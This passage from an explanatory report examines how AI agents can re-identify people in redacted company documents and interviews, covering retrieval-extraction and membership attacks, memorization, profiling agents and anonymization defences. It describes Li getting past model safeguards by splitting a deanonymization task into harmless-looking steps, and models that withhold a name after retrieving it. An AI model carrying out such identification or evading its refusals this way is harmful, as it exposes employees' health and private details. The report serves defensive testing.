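| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With four or more ratings, the agents roughly matched or beat the older method. With two, GPT-5 was well ahead, but Claude 4.5 did no better than the older method and its results varied widely between samples. Claude 4.5 often failed to choose among several plausible candidates, while GPT-5 used weaker hints, such as how close the dates were. The pool of 1,000 was far smaller than the full dataset, so these percentages don't show how either method would do on all of it.

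The researchers took AOL search histories, excluded those in which people had identified themselves, and picked 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. A Gemini agent with web access proposed names, and the researchers confirmed 10 of them against public evidence. Because the researchers chose promising histories, 10 out of 40 does not estimate the rate for AOL users in general. In another test, on 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, the agent identified one person. Most of the other conversations contained too few clues to narrow the person down to less than a broad group.

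The main change since the original attacks is that such attacks now require less skill. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed a scoring method for their problem, while Ko and colleagues described their problem in plain language. A co-worker with access to the shift rotas and a capable agent could do the same.

### Copying passages out of the index

An attacker may prefer to collect as many passages as possible and combine them out of the company's sight. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six such attacks on four collections, including medical conversations and Enron emails. Their main measure is the number of different target passages the search returned, divided by the total number it returned. If 200 questions each return five passages, a score of 60% means the search returned about 600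 different passages, not 60% of the index, which could be many times larger.

Without defences, the scores ranged from 11.7% to 60.9%. More varied questions raised the best score to 71.8%. The scores cover only what the search gives the language model, which must then repeat it. OpenAI's models repeated it more readily than the open models, probably because they follow instructions better. Almohaimeed and colleagues mention an earlier attack that needed 250 prompts to copy 89 passages of medical dialogue.

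None of the four defences that Qi and colleagues tested stopped every attack. A filter that rejected suspicious questions blocked most attacks but missed the one that used ordinary-looking questions, although that attack obtained paraphrases and less sensitive detail. Ignoring passages that matched the question poorly gave the strongest protection. With a high enough threshold, nearly all attacks obtained almost nothing, but the search also missed many useful passages. Storing text as a graph increased the leakage, because short statements of who did what contain more private information per word. Cutting documents into pieces of fixed length reduced the amount the attacks obtained.

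Redaction before indexing helps because an attacker can only copy what the index contains. Zhu and colleagues argue that later filters cannot fully remove the risk once the original text reaches the model, so the protection has to come earlier. An outsider who copied passage A would get the diagnosis with [PERSON] in place of the name. But an attacker who copied 600 redacted passages could compare the clues in each for as long as they liked, and the comparison would leave no trace in the assistant's logs.

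### Finding out that a document exists

Redaction does much less to hide whether a document is in the index. In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker has a copy of the document and can only ask the assistant questions and read its answers. The attacker asks five detailed questions that the document would answer. A separate language model then checks whether the document supports statements in the replies. Many supported statements suggest that the assistant has the document, and replies such as "I don't know" count as evidence that it doesn't.

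Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three public scientific collections with four small open models. The method's AUC, the probability that it scores a document in the index higher than one outside it, ranged from 0.757 to 0.991 depending on the collection and the model. Guessing would give 0.5. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method found between 31% and 91% of the indexed documents.

Common defences made little difference. With one model, the AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.99 when the system rephrased the question, reordered the passages or told the model not to reveal them. When GPT-4 screened the questions, it recognised only 6% to 26% of the attacks. A detector that looked for unusually close matches to a single document caught more, but it also flagged 52% to 88% of harmless questions, which would make an assistant unusable.

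*E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that turns a document into an exam and infers from an assistant's marks whether the assistant has the document. According to the paper, the details that work best are precise facts such as numbers and dates, names and technical terms, definitions, titles and section numbers, and rules that connect a condition to a result. Removing people's names affects only part of one of these groups, which suggests that redaction would help little against such attacks, although the researchers did not test it as a defence.

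Suppose a manager has seen a draft grievance about their conduct and wants to know whether the employee submitted it. The manager asks the assistant what happened at the stocktake, which shift pattern changed afterwards and what remedy the complaint requests. If the answers match the draft, the grievance is probably on file. The manager already knows who wrote it, so replacing the employee's name with [PERSON] doesn't hide the submission from them.

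## What the model's training memory and web search add

In the shift planner's example, the agent found every link in the company's own index. Suppose the company notices this and removes passage C, the newsletter that names the head of the labelling project. If that person lists the role on a professional networking site, an assistant with web search can still find the name there. The model may even have learned the name in training, from a press release or a trade magazine, in which case it needs no search. The company can't remove the name from the web or the model's memory by redacting its own documents.

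### What a public model remembers

Language models learn by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, and they memorize some of it word for word. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated hundreds of thousands of text samples, picked out those that seemed most likely to be memorized, and checked 1,800 of them against the training data. About 600 were copies, including one that contained a real person's name, email address, phone number and postal address.

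That attack collected whatever the model recited, but a model can also help a curious colleague learn about one particular person without reciting any document. PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026) describes research at TU Berlin and Columbia University, including studies with 458 EU residents, which found that popular models often produce accurate personal information about ordinary people.

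Models also rely partly on memory when they appear to be searching. In tests covered by The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, without any tools. When the researchers gave it a search tool but removed the pages that supported the answers, its score fell to 8.0%. Poor search results apparently led the model away from things it knew. If a company asks its assistant about a passage with search switched on and gets no name, the model may still know the name.

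### A model trained on the company's own documents

A public model is trained mostly on public documents, few of which mention a cold-store team leader's sick leave. But a company may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own documents so that it picks up their vocabulary and style. If those documents include the original health notes, the model may memorize the names that the company removed from the index.

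A colleague could then give the fine-tuned model the redacted sentence from Passage A and ask it to fill in [PERSON]. The model was trained on the same sentence with the real name, so its most likely guess may be that name. A colleague who has already narrowed the candidates to three could also compare the probabilities the model assigns to the sentence with each name filled in.

Removing identifiers before fine-tuning is the direct defence, but it can make the model less useful. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on medical and legal data with and without the personal details, keeping everything else the same. It tested them on tasks that need such details, such as answering from retrieved hospital information or editing a document that the user supplies. The model trained on unredacted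 text gave a usable reply every time. The model trained on redacted text did so in only 64.3% of the medical cases, because it had learned to write placeholders even when it was given the real details. At the company, the occupational-health nurse might ask about a named patient and get a reply with [PERSON] in place of the name.

Redacted training data also keeps any names the redaction tool missed. The company can remove a missed name from the index in minutes, but the only dependable way to remove it from a model is to discard the model and train a new one. Deleting the original notes may not end the company's legal duties either. PPC Land notes that, according to the European Data Protection Board, a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous. For most companies, it is probably safer to leave health and disciplinary files out of fine-tuning and let the assistant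 retrieve them when an authorised person asks.

### AgentDoxx: naming people in redacted interviews

To measure how often a model can name the person in a redacted text, researchers need texts whose subjects they know. For *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) made 822 such texts, starting with people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives and work. Software collected facts from web pages these people had linked to, and GPT-5.4 mini wrote an invented interview with each person about using AI at work.

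Speakers in the interviews hint at details instead of stating them, for example "the hospital I work at". Reviewers removed all personal names, the titles of works by the speaker, and the names of companies the speaker had founded. When 30 people tried to tell the invented interviews from real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Wen and Li asked 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings such as web search on or off, to identify the interviewee. Those with search could run up to ten searches, with results from r/IAmA filtered out. The five best configurations, all with search, named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Without search, three models whose weights anyone can download (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) did so in 15% to 28% of interviews, and GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, did so in 2.8%.

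An attacker with many documents only needs to know which of the model's answers are right. The models rated their confidence in each name they proposed. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those rated "high" or "very high". Identification can also be fast. GPT-5.6 Terra with its reasoning switched off took 13 seconds per interview on average and was right 38.9% of the time.

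Occupation made a large difference. Counting only confident answers, the configurations identified 51% of professors on average and 6% of actors. A professor's university, research field and publications are online and together usually fit only one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast. A warehouse team leader probably has a smaller public record than either.

### How much came from memory

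Wen and Li separated memory from search by checking when the right name first appeared. If the model searched for the name before any result contained it, the name came from the model. If the name first appeared in a result and the model searched for it afterwards, the model had probably found it on the web.

Kimi K3 produced the name from memory in 22.4% of all interviews and found it through search in 19.1%. GLM-5.3 Flash's names were also split almost evenly between memory and search. For the Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting, search supplied three to five times as many names as memory did. As a check, Wen and Li reran Kimi K3 without search. It still identified 81% of the interviews where it had started with the name, and 25% of those where it had found the name on the web.

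Blocking web access would therefore have stopped only about half of Kimi K3's identifications. The split matters to a company choosing a model, since losing web search may affect two models with the same score very differently.

When search returned a page naming the right person, the models identified that person 91.2% of the time. Finding the page was harder, and even the best configuration did so for only 53.3% of interviews. A colleague using the company's assistant has an easier task, because the index is far smaller than the web and mostly concerns the company's staff.

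### Six defences on the same 143 interviews

Wen and Li tested six defences on 143 of the interviews, with 12 of the configurations as attackers. Two defences use Presidio to detect named entities, such as organisations and places, and then mask or reword them. Two others use a small model that learned from records of earlier attacks which words revealed people's identities. The fifth replaces true details with plausible false ones, and the sixth leaves the text unchanged and instructs the attacking model not to identify anyone.

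| Defence | Characters changed | Mean accuracy of 12 attackers | Kimi K3 with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Reword the risky words | 0.91% | 48.4% | 71.3% |
| Mask named entities, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Delete the risky words | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Replace details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
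| Instruct the model not to identify anyone | 0% | 21.6% | 7.0% |

The starting figure of 75.1% is much higher than the 48% that the best attackers reached on the full set of 822 interviews because Wen and Li drew their sample only from the 506 that at least one of the 12 configurations had already identified. The table therefore shows how much each defence helps people who could already be identified, and does not measure the share of all interviewees who are at risk.

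The 13-point gain from masking also needs careful interpretation. Reviewers had already removed the personal names before any attack, so Presidio had little left to find and changed fewer than one character in 200. The experiment shows that a standard tool found few of the clues that remained after the names were gone, not that removing names is useless. Those clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a role, a project and a period of time, and Passage A consists of the same kinds of phrases.

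False details protected people about as well as deleting the risky words. But several attackers noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, attributed the contradictions to transcription errors, and kept their original candidate. In a company's index, false details would also mislead honest users, as invented names do.

### Why an instruction stops the naming more than the finding

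The instruction not to identify anyone had the best average result, but its effect varied widely by model. Accuracy fell to 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.7 Flash still named the right person in 50.3% of cases, and Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose slightly, from 42.7% to 47.6%.

An instruction mainly affects what the model writes in its answer. A model with search works on an interview by building queries from its distinctive details, and the search engine returns matching pages, including any names on them. The model can then withhold a name from its answer, but it has already retrieved it. With the instruction, the right name still appeared in the search results in 43.8% of cases, down from 76.6% without it.

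The model named nobody in 989 cases, but in 37% of these it had already retrieved the person's name, and in 58% it still described the person in some detail. One reply withheld the name but described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, named two institutions and mentioned an unusual type of lectureship, which is enough to find the person with a search engine. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a perfect score, had retrieved the right name for 62% of the interviews. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest setting had done so for 18%, so some models search less when told to protect privacy.

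Ko and colleagues had found that a similar instruction nearly eliminated linking during harmless analysis. Those tasks did not require a name, whereas Wen and Li's attackers were told to find one, so the instruction had to override that order.

The assistant can expose sensitive information even if it leaves an employee's name out of its answer. It may search the web for "cold store team leader alcohol treatment", which sends part of the health note to an outside search provider. The name may also be recorded in the logs or stay in the agent's working memory, and the agent could reveal it in response to the user's next question. The company can prevent the leak to the search provider by switching off web search for questions that retrieve personnel files, which doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

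### Real interviews and real accounts

In December 2025, after redacting some details, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI had conducted with 1,000 workers, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, picked the 24 scientists who mentioned published work and had a model with web search look for the publications. It found the right ones for six of them, taking about four minutes and costing less than 50 cents per interview. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have one author, while papers with several authors only narrow the list.

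Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking steps, such as a request to find a paper on some topic, which looks like ordinary research. When Li reported the results, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, attacked the same collection without splitting up the task. Their agent examined 33 scientists who had talked about past research and proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine correct.

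Lermen and colleagues also tested the accounts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, an agent with web search still identified 226 of the users (67%) and misidentified 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

A larger test started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A language model summarised each person's posts, embeddings produced a shortlist of 100 accounts, one model picked the best candidate, and a stronger model checked that choice and rated its confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of reported matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the people. An adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's method for identifying Netflix users found 0.1%, because it needs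 structured data, which forum posts lack.

Hacker News posts were probably in the models' training data, so memory may have helped. Lermen and colleagues think memory cannot explain the whole result, because letting the model reason for longer raised the share found from 36.0% to 45.1%.

### Why the rates are so far apart

The results for real people range from 3.4% to 67%, and most of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted.

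| Test | People identified | Who could be counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and Li, all real interviews | 43 of 1,250 (3.4%) | Everyone in the collection |
| Li | 6 of 24 (25%) | Scientists who mentioned published work |
| Lermen and colleagues, interviews | 9 of 33 (27%) | Scientists who discussed past research |
| AgentDoxx, best attackers | 47–48% of 822 | People with public pages about themselves |
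| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News | 226 of 338 (67%) | Users who had linked their account to LinkedIn |

Of all 125 scientists, Li found six (4.8%) and Lermen and colleagues found nine (7.2%). These rates are much closer to 3.4%. AgentDoxx is at the other extreme because Wen and Li built each interview from facts on the web, so a matching page nearly always existed. Lermen and colleagues also acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their real name are less careful than most about anonymity.

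The rules for a match differ too. Because nobody knows for certain who gave the real interviews, Wen and Li accepted a match among the 1,250 only if the same name came up in at least three of four separate runs, at least two of them with high confidence. Their first pass named 61 people. After they rechecked those cases and some of the others, 43 matches remained, or 3.4%. They used GPT-5.4 mini, which is not among the strongest models, so a determined attacker today could probably identify more. Of the 43, 27 were also identified through a series of steps that never mentioned identification.

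It also matters whether there is anyone to find. Lermen and colleagues express this with a formula for precision, the share of reported matches that are right:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR).

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the attacker's data. TPR is the chance of finding the right match when there is one, FMR the chance of naming the wrong person when there is a match, and FPIR the chance of naming somebody when there is no match. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 40%, and its FMR and FPIR are both 4%. If every target has a match, 91% of the names it reports are right. If only one target in 20 has a match, that falls to 33%.

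This is a problem for the company. A stranger who uses the web to identify the subject of a health note doesn't know whether that person appears there at all. A colleague knows that the person in passage A is one of the 12,000 staff and that the staff directory lists everyone, so for the colleague π is 1.

Working at a large company offers little protection. In the LinkedIn test, with the threshold set for 90% precision, the full method found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. The amount of text about each person had a bigger effect. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match them again. They matched 3.1% of the users whose two sets had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Passage A alone resembles the one-film case, but a pseudonym such as PERSON_17 links a person's notes, rotas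 and minutes, which moves that person towards the ten-film case.

### Starting from a name

An attacker can also work in the opposite direction, choosing a person and then collecting information about them from the web. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that writes a dossier from sources anyone can query online. The agent worked out a home address from one volunteer's email domain, which abbreviated a street name and house number. It pieced together another volunteer's relationships and revealed an affair. It also guessed time zones from the timestamps on people's software updates.

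爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says the agent profiled about 140 volunteers at roughly $100 each. The 89 who read and rated their dossiers gave them an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. Volunteers estimated that a person would need a median of 30 hours to do the same work.

Three professional investigators also competed with the agent on 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators answered 55% correctly at an average cost of $284. The agent matched them for $16 and reached 78% when it was allowed to spend $70. Seven people are a small sample, and the investigators could not knock on doors or make phone calls, which are part of their normal work.

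Dossiers could help a colleague who has only passage A work out whose diagnosis the health note gives. At $100 each, profiles of all 60 cold-store team leaders would cost $6,000, and profiles of the three who are away would cost $300. The colleague could look for signs of illness, or rule out someone whose photographs of a new baby suggest another reason for being away.

They could also lead to the wrong person. According to 爱范儿, 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. In one case, a family had made a Facebook account for its cat, and the agent concluded that the account belonged to the volunteer's sister. Volunteers judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm.

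Planting false information offers little protection here either. The researchers had one volunteer add an invented girlfriend to a paper's acknowledgements and change a birth year, a home town and some employment dates online. The agent concluded that the person was deliberately blurring their record. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, raising the agent's costs by 5%.

### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

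A language model that can tell which details identify a person can also help defenders remove them, and it is not limited to a fixed list of identifiers. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes AURA, a system built on this idea.

AURA begins with eight standard details, such as age, location and occupation. A model with web search then reads the text and adds any others that could identify this particular person. One model tries to infer these details from the text, and another rewrites it to prevent this. They repeat this until the first model can't infer any of the details or they reach a limit. AURA then compares the result with the original and blanks out only the words that changed.

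It then writes several sets of replacements for the blanks. For each set, a simulated attacker tries again to infer the details, and another model estimates how much useful content was lost. AURA picks the version that reveals the least and considers lost content only to break ties.

Li and colleagues tested the rewriting on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews, all of which an earlier attack had linked to a person or a small group. Three models with web search acted as attackers. To measure what the rewriting preserved, they counted how many pairs of facts a reader could still recover, where each pair combined a fact about the person's background with one about what they had said.

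| Method | Re-identified, of 53 (lowest and highest of three attackers) | Information kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier attacker-guided rewriter | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard details only | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA, with details added for each text | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

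Adding details for each text reduced the number of people identified, with almost no additional loss of information. But a prompt can easily go wrong. The detailed instructions for the one-off rewrites listed what to preserve as well as what to change, and the result protected people little better than Presidio did.

AURA's protection removes about a quarter of the information and reduces accuracy somewhat. In a separate study, recruited readers compared 122 rewritten passages with their originals and judged 86.9% of them faithful. A researcher who studies attitudes across hundreds of interviews can tolerate the unfaithful ones. But if a company indexed rewritten documents, its assistant would present an altered return date or medical restriction as fact, and nobody reading the answer could tell. The company would need to keep the originals for people who make decisions about staff.

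AURA might turn passage A into "A supervisor at one of our sites is away for treatment and will return later this year". This removes the job, the site and the spring launch, so the passage no longer points to the labelling project, but the shift planner loses the return date.

The published results probably overstate how well this would work at the company. The attackers in the test searched the public web and had none of a colleague's inside knowledge. Li and colleagues caution that their results do not establish protection against future models, and stronger attackers than the three they tested are already available. The researchers suggest using a web-search agent to find risky details before release. The company could give that agent its internal index instead of the web, so that it looks for links a colleague could follow and sends none of the health note to a search provider.

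## Testing a redacted index before people use it

The company can attack its redacted index before staff start using it, to measure what sensitive information the index still reveals. Because the company keeps the original documents, it can check every name an attacker proposes, which outside researchers usually cannot do. Before the first attack, it has to decide whom to look for and what to assume the attacker already knows.

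### Choosing the people and the attacker's knowledge

The occupational-health nurse is already allowed to read the notes, so the nurse could prepare the answer key, a list of which redacted documents concern which employees. The key stays outside the index. The company would draw some test subjects at random from its 12,000 staff and add everyone whose redacted documents contain details that fit fewer than ten people, such as the cold-store team leader. It also needs to include some employees who have no health note, because any diagnosis the assistant gives for them is an error.

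Testing with invented employees would avoid exposing real people's secrets. The company could plant a fictional team leader's health note, rota and newsletter mention, and see whether the assistant links them. This test cannot show what the assistant could add from web search or its model's training data, because neither contains anything about a fictional person. Some test subjects therefore have to be real, and volunteers are the easiest to justify.

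Before running any tests, the testers should write down what each attacker is assumed to know, so that nobody can change those assumptions afterwards to get a better result.

| Attacker | Knows at the start |
| --- | --- |
| Thief with a stolen password | Nothing beyond what the assistant and the web supply |
| Colleague at another site | That a cold-store team leader is away |
| Colleague at the cold store | Who the 60 team leaders are and which three are away |
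| Line manager | The wording of a draft grievance |

The EDPB draft warns against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and people also identify others by accident. The cold-store colleague therefore belongs in the test even if nobody there seems likely to try to identify anyone.

### Running the attack

Testers should attack the index with an agent that has the same search tools, account permissions and web access that users will have. If staff can paste passages into a stronger public model, the testers should use that model too. They should give the agent a redacted passage and ask whom it describes, and give it a name and ask what is wrong with that person. They should also ask ordinary work questions, like the shift planner's, and check whether the answers expose anyone. Agents don't take the same steps every time, so testers should run each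 attack several times.

A model's refusal is weak evidence that the index is safe. Testers should split attacks into harmless-looking steps, as Li did, or they will mostly measure how readily the model refuses.

The testers need a log of every passage the agent retrieved and every query it sent to the web, as well as its final answer. In the AgentDoxx tests, models that named nobody had often retrieved the right name. *PrivMeSA* (2026) presents a medical assistant that consults outside specialist models, along with a way to score such a log. A language model reads all the messages the specialists received during one hospital visit and extracts details such as age, vital signs and the number of earlier visits. The researchers then count how many of the 205,504 patients in a register fit those details. They treat ten or fewer as a re-identification, following the US Medicare agency's rule that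 published tables must hide groups of fewer than 11 patients. The company could match the details in its own logs against the staff directory, which would show when they fit only a few employees, even if the agent never named one.

Two extra runs make the results easier to interpret. The first uses the unredacted documents. If the attacker fails there, the attack is too weak to test the redaction. The second uses the redacted index with every document about the target removed. The EDPB draft suggests this comparison to decide whether an inference about someone depends on that person's own data. If the agent still guesses alcohol dependence for the team leader in this run, the guess did not come from the health note or any other document about them.

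### Counting right and wrong names

For every attack, the testers record whether the agent named the right person, the wrong person or nobody. If it names someone for 20 of 100 redacted notes and gets 12 right, it has identified 12% of the people, and 60% of its answers are correct. It has also attributed eight illnesses to colleagues who may not have them, which would be missed if the testers counted only correct names.

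The result also needs to be compared with guessing. In *Surrogator*, the German Medizininformatik-Initiative reports that a language model scored about 50%, no better than chance, when it tried to re-identify the output of the initiative's pseudonymisation tool. That is reassuring only if the model was choosing between two options. An attacker who picked the right employee out of 12,000 half the time would be doing far better than chance.

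People can do part of the testing. Builtjes (2026) tested a Dutch tool that replaces identifiers in medical reports with realistic invented ones by having five readers try to pick out the real ones it had missed. This method suits a company that uses invented names, but it tests only whether missed identifiers stand out, not whether readers can work out whom a report describes.

### Counting the facts an attacker learns

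A curious colleague often already knows a name and wants the diagnosis, so the test also has to measure how much an attacker learns. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *A False Sense of Privacy*. They used patient descriptions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions, and conversations between the public and ChatGPT from WildChat.

A language model first split each original record into claims, meaning single facts such as a patient's age or a test result. The researchers then paraphrased three randomly chosen claims from a record to serve as the attacker's knowledge. A search model compared each of the three with the claims in the redacted records, and the attacker picked the record that matched most often. A language model then compared each claim in the original record with the record the attacker had picked, and rated it on a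 three-point scale from identical to unsupported. The researchers averaged these ratings to calculate the share of the original information that the attacker could still infer.

| Treatment | Still inferable, MedQA | Still inferable, WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing identifiers | 74% | 74% |
| Language model removes details, then paraphrases | 67% | 62% |
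| Model trained to spot and generalise personal disclosures | 45% | 71% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 47% | 54% |
| New records written by a model trained on the originals | 48% | 17% |

The last row shows results for synthesis without a formal privacy guarantee. On MedQA, the model that wrote the new records received each exam question and its answer as a prompt, so each new record stayed tied to one original. On WildChat it had no such prompt, which explains much of the drop to 17%.

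The Azure tool lowered the figure from 85% for untouched text to 74%, which is roughly what one should expect from software that deletes names. Exam questions rarely name their patients, so the tool had little to remove, and the symptoms and test results that make up most of each record are not identifiers. The 74% is therefore not the share of identifiers the tool missed.

The main objection is that the attacker's knowledge came from the record itself. A real colleague misremembers some facts and knows others that aren't in the record. Narayanan and Shmatikov added errors to what their Netflix attacker knew, but Xin and colleagues only reworded the facts, so each clue was true and had a match in the original. The attacker was also always looking for someone whose record was in the collection.

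Xin and colleagues answered part of this objection. The three claims alone accounted for only 20% of the information on MedQA and 35% on WildChat, so most of the 74% came from the redacted records. After redaction with the Azure tool, an attacker who knew a record's first three claims, usually things like age, sex and main complaint, found the right MedQA record 62% of the time. With the last three, often laboratory results, the rate was 82%. A colleague is much more likely to know the first three, so the 62% rate, which is still high, is the better guide.

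The company can keep the method and replace the random claims with the knowledge in its attacker table. Passage A contains four claims: the job, the site, the return after the spring launch, and the treatment for alcohol dependence. A cold-store colleague already knows the first three, so the test should score only the treatment. An average over all claims would give the diagnosis the same weight as the site.

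Word overlap is a poor measure of privacy. When Xin and colleagues used it, the unaltered MedQA records scored 0.71 out of 1 for privacy, mainly because the word-matching search often retrieved the wrong record once the clues were paraphrased.

### The German study that found pseudonymisation very safe

Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *The Text Beside the Image*. They combined 13 detectors, from pattern rules to large language models, and replaced any word that at least one of them flagged as identifying. They tested this on 400 German hospital discharge letters, 1,268 court judgments, 5,994 news and other documents in three languages, and 58,636 Enron emails. In an October post with the same title, Maier (2026) concluded that pseudonymising clinical free text "has become very safe" with enough detectors.

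The detectors missed one of 2,800 mentions of people in the letters. Maier and colleagues then ran three attacks on the redacted text. The first tried to match the most common invented names with the most common real names, and it recovered nobody. The second compared the words around a mention with the words that usually surround each candidate. On the emails, it ranked the right person first, out of 3,697 candidates, for 72% of unredacted mentions and 0.93% of redacted ones. The third, which could train on labelled examples, reached 3.94% on redacted mentions. When the researchers replaced a word only if at least two detectors agreed, the number of names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the second attack's success rate on redacted mentions rose from 0.93% to 5.09%. Maier recommends putting effort into finding more names rather than into cleverer substitutes.

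In the third attack, a language model chose among ten candidate names for one mention, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. For the court judgments, the model was right 99.5% of the time on the original text, 11% when invented names replaced the real ones, and 34% when the label [PERSON] replaced them. Maier and colleagues think the model remembered the published cases, and that the invented names misled it but the neutral label did not. However, an attacker who knows the names are invented can change them to [PERSON] and reach 34%. For the discharge letters, which are not public, accuracy stayed near 10% with either replacement.

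The evidence from the discharge letters is weaker than "very safe" suggests. The researchers inserted the patients' names into letters that had already been de-identified, and they left the dates in. Even in the unredacted letters, the word-comparison attack found only 2.73% of people, because more than half of them appeared in a single document and discharge letters are worded similarly. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero result after redaction is therefore due more to the letters than to the redaction. The emails are better evidence and more closely resemble a company's files.

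The two studies measure different things, so their results do not conflict. Maier and colleagues test whether someone can restore a missing name using the surrounding words, the frequency of names or a shortlist. Xin and colleagues assume the attacker already knows something about a person and measure how much more the redacted text reveals. A discharge letter with every name replaced and every symptom left in would do well on the first test and badly on the second, as would passage A. The German result is good evidence that a company can remove nearly all names from its documents if it runs enough detectors, but it does not cover an agent that reads the health note, searches the newsletter and compares both with the staff directory.

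### What the redaction costs users

Thirteen detectors together also flag many words that identify nobody. Maier and colleagues' combination altered about 38% of the ordinary words in the emails and 13% in the discharge letters. An assistant working from such emails would struggle with questions unrelated to privacy.

To measure how much redaction reduces an index's usefulness, a company can ask the original and redacted indexes ordinary questions with known answers, such as when a delivery is due or who may approve overtime. It should also ask the model the same questions without any documents, because the model may answer some from general knowledge. In a study by Xin and colleagues, a model answered 69% of exam questions correctly with the original patient descriptions, 62% after the descriptions had been repeatedly rewritten, and 44% with no descriptions. The original descriptions therefore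 added 25 percentage points, and rewriting removed seven of them, or more than a quarter. Comparing only the first two scores would make the loss look smaller.

An average score can hide poor results on important tasks, such as the shift planner looking up the team leader's return date or the nurse finding a patient's notes. The company should report results for these tasks separately from results for questions about the canteen.

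### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent tries to identify 100 randomly chosen employees and identifies none. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At p = 3%, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so by the usual 95% standard the company can rule out only rates above about 3%. For 12,000 staff, 3% is 360 people.

A convenient approximation is that n trials without a success allow a rate of up to about 3/n.

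| Trials with no success | Highest rate still plausible | Staff, of 12,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 360 |
| 300 | 1% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 36 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12 |

One success in 100 trials raises the limit to about 4.7%, or 560 people. To be 95% sure that no employee is exposed, the company would have to test 11,400 of the 12,000.

Random sampling is also likely to miss the people most at risk. A sample of 100 has about a 2.5% chance of including any of the three absent team leaders, so the company should test everyone in a small group separately and keep those results out of the average.

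Testing the whole workforce may be affordable. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each attempt to identify a forum user. At that price, one attempt on each of the company's 12,000 employees would cost $12,000 to $48,000. Testing everyone removes the sampling problem, but the result applies only to the attacker that the company tested. A better model, or a colleague who knows one more fact, could identify employees whom the test did not.

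### The American list and its critics

The law provides standards for judging such results. In the United States, the health-privacy rules known as HIPAA give hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify records. Under the first, Safe Harbor, they remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, small geographic areas and record numbers, and must not know that what remains could identify someone. Safe Harbor requires no test. Under the second, Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a person from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results.

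HIPAA generally doesn't cover the files a company keeps as an employer, but many redaction tools follow its list of identifiers, which doesn't include ordinary job titles. HIPAA's other method, expert determination, is closer to the test described here because the expert considers who will receive the data and what else they can obtain.

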